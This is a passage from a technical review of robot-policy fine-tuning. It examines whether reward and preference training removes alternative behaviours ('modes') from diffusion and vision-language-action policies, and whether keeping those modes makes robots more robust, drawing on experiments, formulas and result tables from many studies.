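Longhini and colleagues' remedy, Behavioral Mode Discovery, does not require anyone to label the modes or know how many there are. It adds a code to the policy's input and rewards the policy when different codes lead to visibly different behaviour. It works as follows:

1. At the start of each rollout, the computer draws a code z at random from a fixed list and keeps it until the rollout ends.
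2. A steering network chooses the noise from the code and the robot's current state, and the diffusion policy turns that noise into an action.
3. A classifier looks at the state that the robot reaches and estimates the probability q(z|s) that the rollout's code was z.
4. The policy receives a bonus that is larger when the classifier gives the correct code a higher probability.

If p(z) is the chance of drawing the code in the first place and λ sets the strength of the bonus, the bonus at each step is

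λ (log q(z|s) − log p(z))

Suppose there are two codes, each with p(z) = 1/2. If code 1 always sends the robot left round an obstacle and code 2 always sends it right, the classifier can identify the code from the robot's position, and the bonus is λ log 2, or 0.69λ. If both codes send the robot left by the same path, the classifier can do no better than chance, and the bonus is zero. A policy that abandons the right-hand route therefore loses 0.69λ at every step where the classifier could have told the two routes apart. The bonus rewards distinguishable behaviour whatever the proportions in the reference policy, whereas a KL penalty depends on those proportions.

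With λ set to 1, the average bonus is a lower bound on the mutual information between codes and states, which measures how much knowing the states reduces uncertainty about the code. Longhini and colleagues checked that this bound increases with the number of modes by training policies on demonstrations with one, two and four goals. The estimates were 0.00, 0.58 and 1.06, compared with 0, 0.69 and 1.39 for perfectly distinguishable goals.

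Training has two stages. For the first 200 passes, the steering network receives only the bonus, so that it can find the modes before the task reward starts to favour one of them. The rollouts start short and grow longer, because it is easier to keep behaviour consistent over a short stretch. The second stage adds the task reward to the bonus. It still has to update the classifier and the steering network, because fine-tuning takes the robot into new states. When Longhini and colleagues left out these updates in Lift, the policy never succeeded.

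### What the bonus kept

The table compares each method with and without the bonus.

| Task (possible modes) | Method | Modes solved, without → with bonus | Total success, without → with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift (2) | Residual correction | 1 → 2 | 100% → 99% |
| Lift (2) | Noise steering | 0.7 → 1.7 | 78% → 88% |
| Lift (2) | DPPO, 2 steps | 1 → 1 | 99% → 99% |
| Avoid (24) | Residual correction | 1 → 7.3 | 98% → 99% |
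| Avoid (24) | Noise steering | 2 → 10 | 100% → 100% |
| Avoid (24) | DPPO, 2 steps | 6.3 → 9.7 | 100% → 94% |
| ANYmal (4) | Noise steering | 1 → 3.7 | 100% → 97% |
| Kitchen (24) | Noise steering | 1 → 2.3 | 99% → 82% |

The bonus usually preserved more modes, often with little reduction in success. This is good evidence that a policy can become reliable without becoming narrow. The clearest case is the residual correction in Lift, where the versions with and without the bonus succeeded equally often, but only the version with the bonus could use both sides of the peg.

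But the bonus did not preserve every mode. In Avoid, the best result was ten routes, half of the original 20. In Lift, the bonus made almost no difference to DPPO, which still relied on one side. In Kitchen, it recovered successful sequences that began with the microwave, but one of these sequences disappeared in some training runs, and total success fell by 17 percentage points. In ANYmal, noise steering with the bonus did no better than the residual correction without it.

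One difficulty is that the classifier rewards any visible difference, even a trivial one. Two codes could produce slightly different paths on the left of an obstacle and still earn the full bonus. Longhini and colleagues found different codes that led to the same mode. They added noise to the classifier's input so that it would ignore small differences, and used more codes than modes. After the larger rotation, the residual correction kept only three of the four goals with four codes, but kept all four with eight. For DPPO, eight codes reduced success from 100% to 64%.

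The strength of the bonus, λ, also needs tuning. As λ rose in Lift, the policy's success rate fell because the reward for being distinguishable began to outweigh the reward for lifting the peg.

In principle, a user can choose a mode by setting the code, once someone has found out what each code does. In ANYmal, the same code could lead to different goals in different training runs. The modes do not always depend on the codes. After training the residual correction with the bonus in Lift, Longhini and colleagues removed the steering network and sampled ordinary random noise. The policy still used both sides and averaged 94% success across them.

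Simsir and Oguz instead preserve modes by limiting how far fine-tuning can move the noise. Their network adds a shift to each noise sample, and training keeps the average squared size of the shift close to a limit, δ. In the four-goal test, the policy kept several goals with δ at 0.01 or 0.05 but collapsed to one at 0.1. In Avoid, it kept several routes at 0.05 and concentrated on a narrower route at 0.3.

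Lowering δ can therefore give a developer more modes but less reward. However, performance on the paper's other benchmarks was generally strong only when δ was above 0.1, and most of the experiments used 0.35. A given δ may affect different tasks differently, so these figures do not prove that good performance requires collapse. They suggest that a developer who tunes δ for reward alone may choose a value that loses modes.

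### Growing similarity in a vision-language-action model

The policies in these experiments were mostly small and trained for one task. A vision-language-action model is a much larger policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. *ExToken* (Kong, Qing and colleagues, 2026) studied how the rollouts of one such model, OpenVLA-OFT, change during reward fine-tuning. The model began from a single demonstration and was then trained with GRPO on simulated object-handling tasks, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

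Kong and colleagues used a video model to convert each rollout into a list of numbers, then measured how similar the rollouts were. Similarity rose steadily throughout training, while success levelled off early. They call this loss of variety "action mode collapse" and argue that the policy stopped improving because it kept repeating similar attempts.

One experiment tested whether variety helps by having the model produce 1,024 rollouts per update and training it on only the 512 most varied. The model learned about as well as with all 1,024, and much better than with 512 ordinary rollouts. Since the two smaller sets were the same size, this is good evidence that varied rollouts make training more efficient, but it does not show that the finished policy needs several modes.

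The rise in similarity is weaker evidence that the model lost legitimate alternatives. Rollouts can fail in many ways, so a model that fails less often tends to produce more similar videos. *Many Ways to Succeed* (2026) reports a case where similarity rose across all rollouts but fell among the successful ones. A model that starts from one demonstration may also have had only one successful way to do each task. Datres and colleagues estimated barely more than one mode per situation in the demonstrations for LIBERO, the benchmark these tasks come from.

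*Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025) compares successful strategies more directly. It used reinforcement learning to generate training data for vision-language-action models. The standard method converged on one dominant strategy with little variation, while a method designed to find several strategies found distinct, valid ones.

Kong and colleagues' remedy, ExToken, resembles Behavioral Mode Discovery but takes its codes from demonstrations. It groups videos of the demonstrations into clusters, six in the main experiments, and gives each cluster a token that is added to the model's input. During reinforcement learning, different tokens lead the policy to attempt tasks in different ways. ExToken averaged 98.2% success across four sets of simulated tasks, compared with 96.8% for ordinary GRPO with the same number of rollouts.

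ExToken uses variety mainly as a training aid. In the finished robot, another network uses the starting scene to pick the token with the highest predicted chance of success. The robot may act differently in different scenes, but it uses only one token for any given scene. To offer users a choice, a developer would have to let them set the token.

### What these results imply for human preferences

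None of these experiments trained a policy on human judgements, so they cannot show that people's preferences removed a mode. Some of the findings should still apply to preference fine-tuning, because RLHF also uses reinforcement learning to increase a numerical reward, and the update works the same way whether that reward comes from a simulator or from a model of what people prefer. If training can lose three of four equally rewarded goals, a reward model that correctly scores all four as equal will not necessarily preserve them.

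Preference alignment may cause a quite different amount of mode loss. RLHF usually includes a KL penalty, which DPPO lacks. DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, so a mode does not drop out of its training data just because the policy has stopped using it. Reward fine-tuning can include a KL penalty too. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises departures from the starting model, whereas the GRPO objective in *RLinf-VLA* (2025), the training framework that Kong and colleagues used, does not. A fair comparison between preferences and task rewards would need the same penalty for both.

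These experiments also do not show which modes human preferences would remove. If Longhini and colleagues are right about path length, a task reward in Avoid favours short routes. People watching the same rollouts might prefer a longer route that stays well clear of the obstacles, and training on their judgements could then remove the short ones. They might also disagree or have no preference. To find out, a researcher could start with the policy that solved 20 routes, ask people to compare successful rollouts, and count the routes again after training on their answers.

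## What preference fine-tuning of robot policies has been shown to do

Several groups have trained robot policies on preferences instead of task rewards, often changing the robot's behaviour a great deal. It is much less clear which modes remained afterwards, because most groups measured only success or agreement with the preferred behaviour.

### Preference training without a likelihood

DPO requires the probability of each output under both the new policy and the reference policy. This is easy to compute for a language model, because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its words. A diffusion policy can reach the same action through countless sequences of noisy intermediate actions, and adding up all their probabilities is impractical.

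The usual substitute is the denoising error. The computer takes a recorded action, adds known noise to it, and measures the squared distance between that noise and the policy's prediction of it. The error tends to be low for actions that the policy is likely to produce. Let e(w) be the error on a preferred segment of behaviour, e(l) the error on a rejected one, and e_ref the same errors under the reference policy. Diffusion-DPO, a method first developed for image models, minimises

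−log σ( β [ (e_ref(w) − e(w)) + (e(l) − e_ref(l)) ] )

The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes in error, so it can fall even when the policy gets worse at both segments. Suppose both errors start at 0.10. If training lowers the preferred segment's error to 0.08 and raises the rejected one's to 0.12, the gap is 0.04. If training instead raises them to 0.30 and 0.50, the gap is 0.20 and the loss is lower.

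This differs from choosing one mode, where a policy drops the right-hand route and goes left more often than before. When both routes become less likely, the lost probability must go to other actions, which may include driving into the obstacle. For example, a policy might go from 50% left and 50% right to 30% left, 3% right and 67% crashes. Left is now ten times as likely as right, as the preference data favoured, but most runs fail.

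In *PrefPI*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) used Diffusion-DPO as a baseline for their own method and found that training was unstable, because the policy could lower its loss by getting worse at rejected behaviour without improving at preferred behaviour. They had to cap the credit for rising error on rejected samples at 0.02 and penalise any further rise.

### Holding on to the original data

Shan, Fan and colleagues (2024) earlier proposed a different remedy in *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies*. They argue that the reference errors in Diffusion-DPO are fixed numbers that shift the loss without keeping the new policy's errors low. They dropped the reference errors and added a penalty on the new policy's average denoising error over the original dataset, which approximates a forward KL penalty.

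They tested the method on MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and D4RL, which includes simulated walking, hopping and running. A script, not a person, labelled the pairs of segments. With each of two preference datasets, the method had the highest success rate on four of six MetaWorld tasks. They also compared three versions of the preference loss on six tasks. The table gives the change in success rate or score relative to its value before preference training.

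| Task | Forward KL | Reverse KL (Diffusion-DPO) | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door Open | +40% | +22% | −42% |
| Drawer Open | +47% | +7% | −74% |
| Button Press | +59% | +61% | −100% |
| Walker | +75% | −89% | −95% |
| Hopper | +65% | −34% | −98% |
| Half-cheetah | +15% | −45% | −101% |

Shan and colleagues also tracked denoising errors during training on Drawer Open and Walker. Without a penalty, the policy ranked more pairs correctly over time, but its errors rose sharply on both preferred and rejected segments. This problem was milder with the reverse-KL penalty and largely absent with the forward-KL penalty.

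This is good evidence that preference training can destroy a diffusion policy's competence, but not evidence about modes, because a policy that scores 74% worse on Drawer Open has mostly stopped opening the drawer in any way. It also doesn't settle the dispute over the direction of the KL penalty, because only the forward-KL version kept training on the original data, and that difference may matter more than the direction. The formulas for the two targets also showed that a forward penalty does not guarantee that every mode survives.

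A toy experiment by the same group is more relevant to the question. A small diffusion model learned to produce points from several separate clusters in a plane, and was then fine-tuned on scripted preferences for points further up and to the right. With the forward penalty, most points stayed inside the clusters and had fairly high rewards, whereas with the reverse penalty, many landed outside any cluster. Shan and colleagues did not report how many clusters each model still used.

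They treat the stray points as a failure of the reverse penalty, but the exact target may also contain such points. Suppose a cluster is a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the reward rises by one per unit of distance in one direction. The target under the usual penalty is then the same bell curve shifted by s²/β in that direction. With s = 1 and β = 0.1, the shift is ten standard deviations, so even a perfectly trained policy would produce points outside the original cluster.

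### Preferences supplied by people

In *FDPP*, Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025) ran a trained diffusion policy on Push-T and had a human annotator compare randomly chosen pairs of moments from its rollouts. The annotator preferred moments when the robot's pusher was outside a forbidden area in one corner, and could also call two moments equal. The researchers trained a reward model on 1,024 pairs, then used reinforcement learning to fine-tune the policy on that reward, with a KL penalty at every denoising step.

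The share of rollouts that avoided the area rose from 0% to 100%. Success fell from 98% to 90%, and the average rollout grew from 58 steps to 120 because the robot had to take a longer route. In a block-stacking task, preferences for better-centred or better-aligned blocks raised success from 88% to 92% and 96%. The penalty mattered most on Push-T, where a weak penalty let the policy overfit to the learned reward and become much worse at the task, while a strong one hardly changed the policy.

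Fine-tuning removed behaviour here, but that behaviour broke a rule the researchers had set, so it was not a legitimate alternative. Chen and colleagues did not count how many ways of pushing the block remained. Their reward model suggests how a permitted route could score lower by accident. The model gave low rewards inside the forbidden area and higher ones on the other side of the table, but its rewards stayed near zero in places the original policy had never visited. A permitted route through those places could therefore score below a familiar permitted one, even though no one had compared the two.

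The cloth-folding experiments in *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* used human demonstrations instead of comparisons. People demonstrated three ways of folding each of three garments. For each garment, one style supplied 60 winning demonstrations, another supplied 60 losing ones, and the third trained the reference policy. The best of four preference methods outscored ordinary imitation of the winning style in all nine tests, but plain DPO did worse than imitation in four of them.

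The paper describes the reference style as a different but acceptable way to fold the garment, so it is a good candidate for a legitimate alternative. But the researchers scored the robots only on the winning style and did not test whether they could still fold in the reference style. The reference policy had also learned only one style, so the experiment could show one style replacing another, but not a policy with several styles losing some of them.

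### Steering a policy towards a chosen mode

*RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) contains the closest thing to a count of modes before and after preference training. Its method avoids the denoising-error substitute by treating the whole chain of denoising steps as the output. Each step is drawn from a bell curve with a known centre and width, so the probability of a particular chain is easy to calculate.

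For each of five simulated tasks, the researchers chose one mode, collected rollouts in that mode and in others, and paired every rollout in the chosen mode with every rollout in another mode. In the Avoid task, 20 left-hand and 20 right-hand rollouts gave 400 pairs, and the left-hand rollout was preferred in every pair. The table shows the results.

| Task (chosen mode) | Success, before → after | Rollouts in the chosen mode, before → after |
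|---|---|---|
| Avoid (pass on the left) | 78% → 88% | 20% → 88% |
| Pushing (red block to red target) | 58% → 53% | 20% → 68% |
| Sorting (red block first) | 82% → 84% | 23% → 38% |
| Aligning (push from inside) | 5% → 12% | 82% → 90% |
| Stacking (red, blue, green) | 23% → 29% | 26% → 52% |

In Avoid, the original policy must have succeeded by a route other than the left-hand one in at least 57% of rollouts. After training, the success rate equalled the share of left-hand rollouts, even when the researchers corrupted some of the labels. This suggests that no successful rollout still went right. However, 100 rollouts could easily have missed a route that the policy takes up to about 3% of the time, and Vatsa and colleagues did not try to bring the right-hand route back.

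Sorting gives the opposite result. After training, at least 45% of rollouts successfully completed the task in the order that had lost every comparison. The exact target gives that order zero probability, so training must have stopped far short of the target. The nominal penalty does not explain the difference between the tasks, because it was weaker in Sorting (β = 0.005) than in Avoid (β = 0.1). Preference training therefore does not always leave a policy with one mode, even when that mode wins every comparison.

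The loss of the right-hand route in Avoid is also weak evidence against preference alignment. Vatsa and colleagues used labels that favoured going left, and the policy learned to go left. When they favoured the side that the original policy already preferred, 84% of rollouts took that side, so the outcome depended more on the labels than on one side being easier. The labels had no option for accepting both sides. The measure covers only the share of rollouts in the chosen mode, so it does not show how many of the 24 routes in Avoid survived.

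The method was designed mainly to handle wrong labels. Ordinary DPO trains a policy to satisfy every comparison, whereas this method requires it to satisfy only a set fraction. If the developer expects up to 30% of the labels to be wrong, agreement with 70% is enough. With 30% of the labels reversed, the robot still went left in 84% of Avoid rollouts. In Pushing, the policy switched to the other mode once more than half of the labels were reversed.

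This robustness is a drawback when people really disagree, and Vatsa and colleagues list disagreement between annotators among the causes of corrupted labels. If 30% of the judgements came from patients who want a gentle handover and the rest from patients who want a fast one, the data would look just like unanimous support for speed with 30% of the labels reversed. The method would then discard the minority's judgements as mistakes.

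Vatsa and colleagues also varied β in Avoid, with 20% of the labels reversed. At β = 1 the policy stayed in its original mode, and at very small values its movements were rough and it hit obstacles. A value of 0.1 worked best. They chose β for success and agreement with the labels, and did not look for a value at which the policy kept using both sides.

### Successful runs against failed ones

Researchers have also applied preference methods to vision-language-action models, usually treating successful rollouts as the preferred ones. GRAPE (2024) compares a successful rollout with a failed one for the same instruction. It scores each rollout by how much more probable its actions have become since the start of training, averaged over all steps, and trains the model to score the successful rollout higher.

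*STARE-VLA* (Xu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) refined GRAPE by splitting each rollout into stages such as reaching, grasping, carrying and placing. Rules based on the positions of the gripper and the object mark the stages and measure how well the robot performed each one. On four simulated tasks, the OpenVLA model succeeded 42% of the time after supervised training alone, 44% with GRAPE added, and 52% with the stage-by-stage version added. With another model, π0.5, GRAPE reduced success from 57% to 54%, while the stage-by-stage version raised it to 61%. Reinforcement learning on task rewards then raised success to 98% for OpenVLA and 92% for π0.5, so preference training accounted for only a small part of the total gain.

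Xu and colleagues report success rates but not modes, and no person expressed a preference between two successful rollouts. Comparing successes with failures is neutral between modes only if the modes succeed equally often. Suppose a robot tries each side of an obstacle 100 times, succeeding 90 times on the left and 60 times on the right. The left accounts for 60% of the successes but only 20% of the failures. If the computer pairs successes with failures at random, 48% of pairs favour the left over the right and 8% favour the right over the left. The robot learns a six-to-one preference for the left, even though it only needs more practice on the right.

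### Who supplied the preferences, and who counted the modes

| Study | Source of the preferences | Modes counted before and after? |
|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues | A script | No |
| Chen and colleagues | A human annotator on Push-T, enforcing a set rule | No |
| Cloth folding | Human demonstrations of assigned styles | No, only the winning style |
| Vatsa and colleagues | The researchers' choice of mode | Only the share in the chosen mode |
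| Xu and colleagues | Task success and rule-based costs | No |

Other recent methods obtain preferences without asking for comparisons. *NeurRAFT* (2026) ranks a motion planner's own samples by their distance from obstacles. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) treats a person's correction as preferable to the robot's action. Such a correction shows that the person rejected one action at one moment, not that they objected to the whole route.

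A limited literature search found no study that let people choose freely between equally successful modes, trained a robot policy on their choices, and counted all the modes before and after training. The claim that human preferences erase legitimate robot behaviours is therefore inferred from the mathematics and from studies that used scripted preferences or task rewards.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

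The experiment needs a reference policy with known modes that work equally well. One may already exist: the peg-lifting policy that Longhini and colleagues trained with their bonus for distinct behaviour, which can use either side of the peg reliably. They also had a rule for assigning each rollout to a mode. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Run the reference policy at least 1,000 times from the same starting position, and record how often it uses each side and how often it succeeds.
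2. Show people pairs of successful rollouts, one from each side and matched for speed and smoothness. Let them answer "equally good", and record who gave each answer.
3. Train policies on the answers with both DPO and RLHF, at several values of β and with about ten random seeds for each.
4. Train other policies on coin-flip labels, and others on the original demonstrations without any preferences.
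5. Count the modes again, and try to bring back any that are missing, for example with starting noise that used to produce them.

The values of β should be chosen so that the theory predicts clearly different results for each. For example, with a 60/40 preference and an evenly split reference policy, β = 0.3 gives a target of 79/21, well apart from the targets at β = 1 and β = 0.1. A thousand rollouts would easily tell the three apart, and so show whether a loss of alternative behaviours comes from the objective or from the training process. If it comes from the objective, a developer could limit it by raising β.

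Training on the coin-flip labels would measure how much the policy narrows when nobody has a preference, which could be a lot. With 400 coin flips, a split of 52.5% to 47.5% is ordinary. If the reward model learns a single value for each side, this split creates a reward gap of 0.1, the same size as the scoring error that had a large effect at β = 0.01 in the earlier calculation. At that β, the experiment would need more than 80,000 judgements to keep the policy's imbalance from a typical chance split below two to one.

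The people's answers would also affect how to interpret a lost mode. If they split 60/40 and the policy uses one side in 99% of rollouts, training has nearly removed an option that many of them preferred. If nearly everyone chooses the same side for a good reason, such as a safer grip, the other side may not have been a legitimate alternative.

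## Whether fewer modes make a policy less robust

The fifth premise is that losing modes does harm. For robots, the main alleged harm is a loss of robustness, because a policy with only one way of doing the task has no backup if conditions change after training.

### What a second route is worth

Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right. Each side is blocked 10% of the time, independently of the other, and an open route always works. A policy that always goes left succeeds 90% of the time. A policy that notices a blockage and switches sides fails only when both sides are blocked, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so it succeeds 99% of the time.

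The improvement comes from noticing that one side is blocked and switching to the other. A policy that picks a side at random and can't tell whether it is blocked still has a 10% chance of picking a blocked side. If the robot can safely fail and try again, random choice helps a little, because the second attempt may go the other way.

| Policy | Success |
|---|---|
| Always goes left | 90% |
| Picks a side at random, one attempt | 90% |
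| Picks each side half of the time, two attempts | 94.5% |
| Picks left 98.3% of the time, two attempts | 90.3% |
| Notices a blockage and switches | 99% |

The 98.3% figure is the target that a 60/40 preference produced at β = 0.1. A policy with that split is very unlikely to find the right-hand route by chance, but it could still reach 99% if a controller could select that route when needed. Robustness therefore depends more on whether a mode is available than on how often the policy uses it.

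The gain also depends on the blockages being independent. If the right is blocked half of the time when the left is blocked, for example because a crowd has filled the room, switching raises success to only 95%. A poor second route also reduces the gain. If the right-hand route works in only 40% of attempts when open, keeping it as a backup gives 93.6% success, but choosing between the two routes at random would lower success to 63%.

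### Robots that try something else

The idea of keeping alternative behaviours in reserve predates diffusion policies. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) gave a six-legged robot a repertoire of about 13,000 gaits. Before deployment, a computer simulated millions of gaits, grouped them by how much of the time each leg touched the ground, and kept the best one it found for each combination of contact times. When the robot was damaged, it tried a promising gait, measured its speed, and revised the predicted speeds of that gait and similar ones. It repeated this until a gait reached more than 90% of the highest speed it still predicted for any gait.

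The researchers damaged the robot by shortening one leg, cutting power to it, or removing one or two legs. The robot then walked at only about 0.04 metres per second with a standard hand-designed gait. Using the repertoire, it typically reached 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second after about eight trials and one minute.

The hand-designed gait is a weak comparison because it could not adapt at all. A more informative test used a similar search without the repertoire, directly adjusting the 36 numbers that define a gait, and found no gait that worked. The robot therefore needed the stored alternatives, although part of their value came from giving it a much smaller space to search. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) later criticised such methods for their heavy computation and their inability to cope with changing, unknown terrain.

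*One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar et al., 2020) trains a single policy to learn several solutions. The paper compares this policy to a walker who remembers several paths through a forest, including slower ones, and can take another when the shortest path closes. Like Behavioral Mode Discovery, the method gives the policy a code and rewards distinguishable behaviour, but only while the policy's task score stays within a set distance of the best known score.

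Researchers trained policies for three simulated walking and running robots, each in one unchanging environment. They then added an obstacle, pushed on a joint or disabled some motors. Each robot tried its five behaviours once and kept the one that scored best. This method was consistently at least as robust as using a single ordinary policy. Five policies trained without the bonus for varied behaviour also usually beat one, so some of the benefit came from having several attempts, but the deliberately varied behaviours did at least as well as those five policies.

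For one of the bodies, the spare behaviours were useful because the best one changed with the force on the joint. With no force, the fifth behaviour was the best, with a score of −72 (scores closer to zero are better). At a force of 300, it dropped to −424, while the first scored −223. At 500 the third was best. At 900 all five scored below −1,200, so none was much use. The method's theoretical guarantee is similarly limited. It covers only changes after which the best behaviour is one that was already nearly optimal in the original environment and still plays out the same way.

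*Learning Multimodal Behaviors from Scratch with Diffusion Policy Gradient* (2024) applied the idea to a diffusion policy. A simulated four-legged robot learned several routes through a maze, each with its own code, and the researchers then added random obstacles. If the robot stayed in one place for ten steps, a simple planner switched it to another code. The robot reached the goal in every trial, while six other methods succeeded in at most half of theirs.

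This test closely matches the two-route calculation, but the other methods lacked the planner and, in most cases, a second route, so the result shows only the combined benefit of the two. Learning longer routes also slowed the robot in the mazes without added obstacles. In one of them, it took an average of 142 steps with the multimodal policy and 83 with the fastest alternative, because it sometimes chose a longer route unnecessarily.

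Alternatives can also come from outside the learned policy. *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes a planner that lists every combination of passing nearby obstacles on the left or right, then compares them. A robot with such a planner could find a route that its policy had stopped using. However, the number of combinations doubles with every obstacle, so four obstacles give 16. If the planner has a fixed number of samples, more modes can also mean fewer samples for each. In *A Multimodal Stochastic Planning Approach for Navigation and Multi-Robot Coordination* (2025), a planner with this limit got better at escaping U-shaped traps as it went from one mode to three, but worse with four.

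### More varied successes during reward fine-tuning

*Many Ways to Succeed* tracked two large vision-language-action models, π0 and π0.5, during reward fine-tuning on simulated pick-and-place tasks. Success rose from 41% to 75% for π0 and from 52% to 77% for π0.5. Over the same period, rollouts became more alike overall, but the successful ones became less alike.

A hypothetical example shows how both can happen. Suppose a policy starts with 40 successes on the left, 5 on the right and 55 failures that are all different in 100 rollouts. After training, it has 50 successes on the left, 30 on the right and 20 failures. The chance that two random rollouts match rises from 16% to 34%, because most of the varied failures have gone. Among successes alone, the chance falls from 80% to 53%, because the policy now succeeds more often on the right.

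The researchers also recorded π0's successes before reward fine-tuning, in 256 attempts from each of 32 starting situations. The fine-tuned model covered the same range of successes in far fewer attempts. This is good evidence that reward fine-tuning need not narrow successful behaviour, even though Longhini and colleagues found that it often did. However, it does not show how many modes the model has, because similarity among successes can also fall when a policy varies one route slightly.

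The same paper introduces DRIVE, a method that rewards a policy for succeeding in different ways. It compares rollouts only within groups of eight that share a task and starting conditions. For each rollout, the computer stores the model's internal representation of the scene at every decision, which gives a sequence of lists of numbers. Comparing two sequences step by step would make a slow grasp look different from a fast one. DRIVE therefore uses the global alignment kernel, which adds up the similarity over every way of matching the two sequences without reversing their order:

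G(t, u) = k(t, u) × [G(t − 1, u) + G(t, u − 1) + G(t − 1, u − 1)]

Here k(t, u) is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between step t of one rollout and step u of the other. The three terms in brackets let either rollout advance alone or both advance together, so a pause in one can match a single step in the other. Comparing each rollout with itself gives two more totals. Dividing the final total for the pair by the square root of their product puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1.

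A rollout's diversity is 1 minus its average similarity to the other seven. DRIVE then rescales diversity among the successes so that the most unusual scores 1 and the most ordinary scores 0. Failures score 0 however unusual they are. The bonus is this score multiplied by a small constant, α (at most 0.1 in the main experiments), and discounted for longer rollouts.

For example, suppose five rollouts succeed on the left, one succeeds on the right and two fail in unrelated ways. If pairs of rollouts on the same side have a similarity of 1 and all other pairs have 0, each left-hand success has a diversity of 1 − 4/7 = 0.43 and the right-hand success has 1. After rescaling, only the right-hand success earns the bonus. If three rollouts succeed on each side instead, all six are equally unusual and none earns it. The bonus therefore favours the rarer route until the two are balanced.

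The researchers also prove that the bonus does not change which policies are optimal, but the proof treats the bonus as a function of the robot's state alone. In practice, the bonus depends on what the other rollouts in the group did. In the example, the right-hand success earns more than the left-hand ones.

### Did the extra variety cause the improvement?

The table gives average success on three sets of simulated tasks. The familiar conditions come from the same range as in training, while the changed ones include new objects, camera angles, lighting, instructions and starting positions.

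| Model and training method | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| π0, ordinary reward fine-tuning | 66.6% | 48.1% |
| π0, DRIVE | 69.3% | 53.4% |
| π0.5, ordinary reward fine-tuning | 85.9% | 71.1% |
| π0.5, more sampling noise | 85.2% | 70.1% |
| π0.5, KL penalty | 87.1% | 71.4% |
| π0.5, Clip-Higher | 85.3% | 72.6% |
| π0.5, DRIVE | 88.2% | 73.1% |

DRIVE did best on average, and its successful rollouts were more varied than those from ordinary reward fine-tuning. The researchers say only that the improvement is "associated with" this variety, and they have good reasons to be cautious.

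With π0.5, DRIVE improved success by 2.3 percentage points under familiar conditions and 2.0 under changed ones. If its main benefit were providing alternative strategies for unfamiliar situations, the gain should have been larger under changed conditions, as it was with π0. Clip-Higher, which lets each update raise the probability of a rewarded action further than usual, has no bonus for variety, yet it came within half a point of DRIVE under changed conditions. On ManiSkill3, the tasks on which the researchers measured similarity, it did slightly better than DRIVE (52.9% to 51.9%).

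The team also tested both methods on a real two-armed robot that had to press a bell or a stapler. Average success under changed conditions was 64.1% (77 of 120 trials) with ordinary reward fine-tuning and 73.3% (88 of 120) with DRIVE. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance more than 10% of the time.

The real-robot tests added distracting objects or changed the tabletop or lighting. None of them blocked a route, so none required the robot to switch strategies. DRIVE also has no mechanism for detecting that one strategy has failed and choosing another. It may instead have helped by exposing the model to more varied situations during training, making each strategy more reliable. Kong and colleagues' finding that OpenVLA-OFT learned more efficiently from varied rollouts fits this explanation.

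A direct test would be to find the most common strategy that a DRIVE-trained policy uses for a task, and block that strategy. If the policy then succeeded by another strategy more often than an ordinary policy did, the difference would be due to the retained modes. A second test could repeat the original changes of lighting and background with the DRIVE policy restricted to its most common strategy. If its success rate stayed the same, the other strategies would not be the reason for the improvement.

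### When variety makes a robot worse

Having several modes can cause failures, because a robot that switches sides each time it plans may turn back and forth in front of the obstacle. *Frequency-Aware Flow Matching for Continuous and Consistent Robotic Action Generation* (2026) shows a mild form of this problem in a simple test with two crossing paths, where an ordinary flow policy kept both modes but moved jerkily.

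Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a more serious case in *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes*. Their simulated robot uses a local map to find the open passages around it. They compared a fixed rule, which picks the passage closest to the goal at every step, with a policy that learned from demonstrations which passage to choose and takes its previous choice as an input. On new maps, the fixed rule switched passages 25 times per 100 steps and succeeded in 67% of cases, while the learned policy switched seven times per 100 steps and succeeded in 95%. In one run, the fixed rule switched 42 times in 108 steps and then hit an obstacle.

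The two versions also differ in other ways, so the memory of the last choice may not explain the whole difference. But results from standard policies also suggest that it matters. On familiar types of map, a diffusion policy and a regression policy both succeeded in about 43% of cases, but the diffusion policy changed direction sharply 3.4 times per 100 steps and the regression policy never did. Being able to represent several routes therefore brought no overall benefit when nothing kept the robot on one of them.

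Wu, Liu and colleagues address the cause more directly in *Execution-Aligned Progressive Noise for Consistent Asynchronous Replanning in Generative Robot Policies* (2026). Their method reuses part of the previous plan's starting noise, shifted by the number of actions the robot has taken since, instead of drawing fresh noise for every plan. On the Avoid task, success rose from 73.1% to 79.0%, and the share of consecutive plans that switched routes fell from 4.0% to 3.2%. They say the policy did not collapse to a single route, but they give no count of routes for this test.

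These results are evidence against choosing a route afresh at every step, but not against having alternatives. A robot can commit to one route and keep the other in reserve. It then needs a rule for when to give up on the first route, because switching too readily would send it back and forth between the two. The maze planner's rule of waiting for ten stationary steps is crude and suits only failures that leave the robot safely standing still.

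Variety can also make a robot harder for people to anticipate. If it passes left and right equally often, a bystander who steps aside has an even chance of stepping into its path. A robot that always passes on the left is easier to work beside. One that goes left unless something visibly blocks the way is nearly as predictable, so variety is a problem mainly when the robot chooses at random. None of these robot studies measured how bystanders reacted. Kumar and colleagues warn that their different behaviours may not all be reliable in the real world if the underlying training is unstable.

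A rare mode is also likely to reach users with little testing. In *MARS Policy*, Jia, An and colleagues (2026) ran each of their policies 10 or 20 times on each real-robot task, which is common practice because such runs are slow. That is too few to show whether a rare mode works. To be 95% confident that a mode fails less than 5% of the time, a tester needs 59 runs of that mode without a failure. If the mode appears in 5% of runs, this would take about 1,180 runs, unless the tester can choose the mode. Even then, checking all 24 routes in Avoid would take 1,416 runs. A developer who can't do that much testing may have good reason to prefer a policy with one well-tested route.

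### Randomness only where the routes divide

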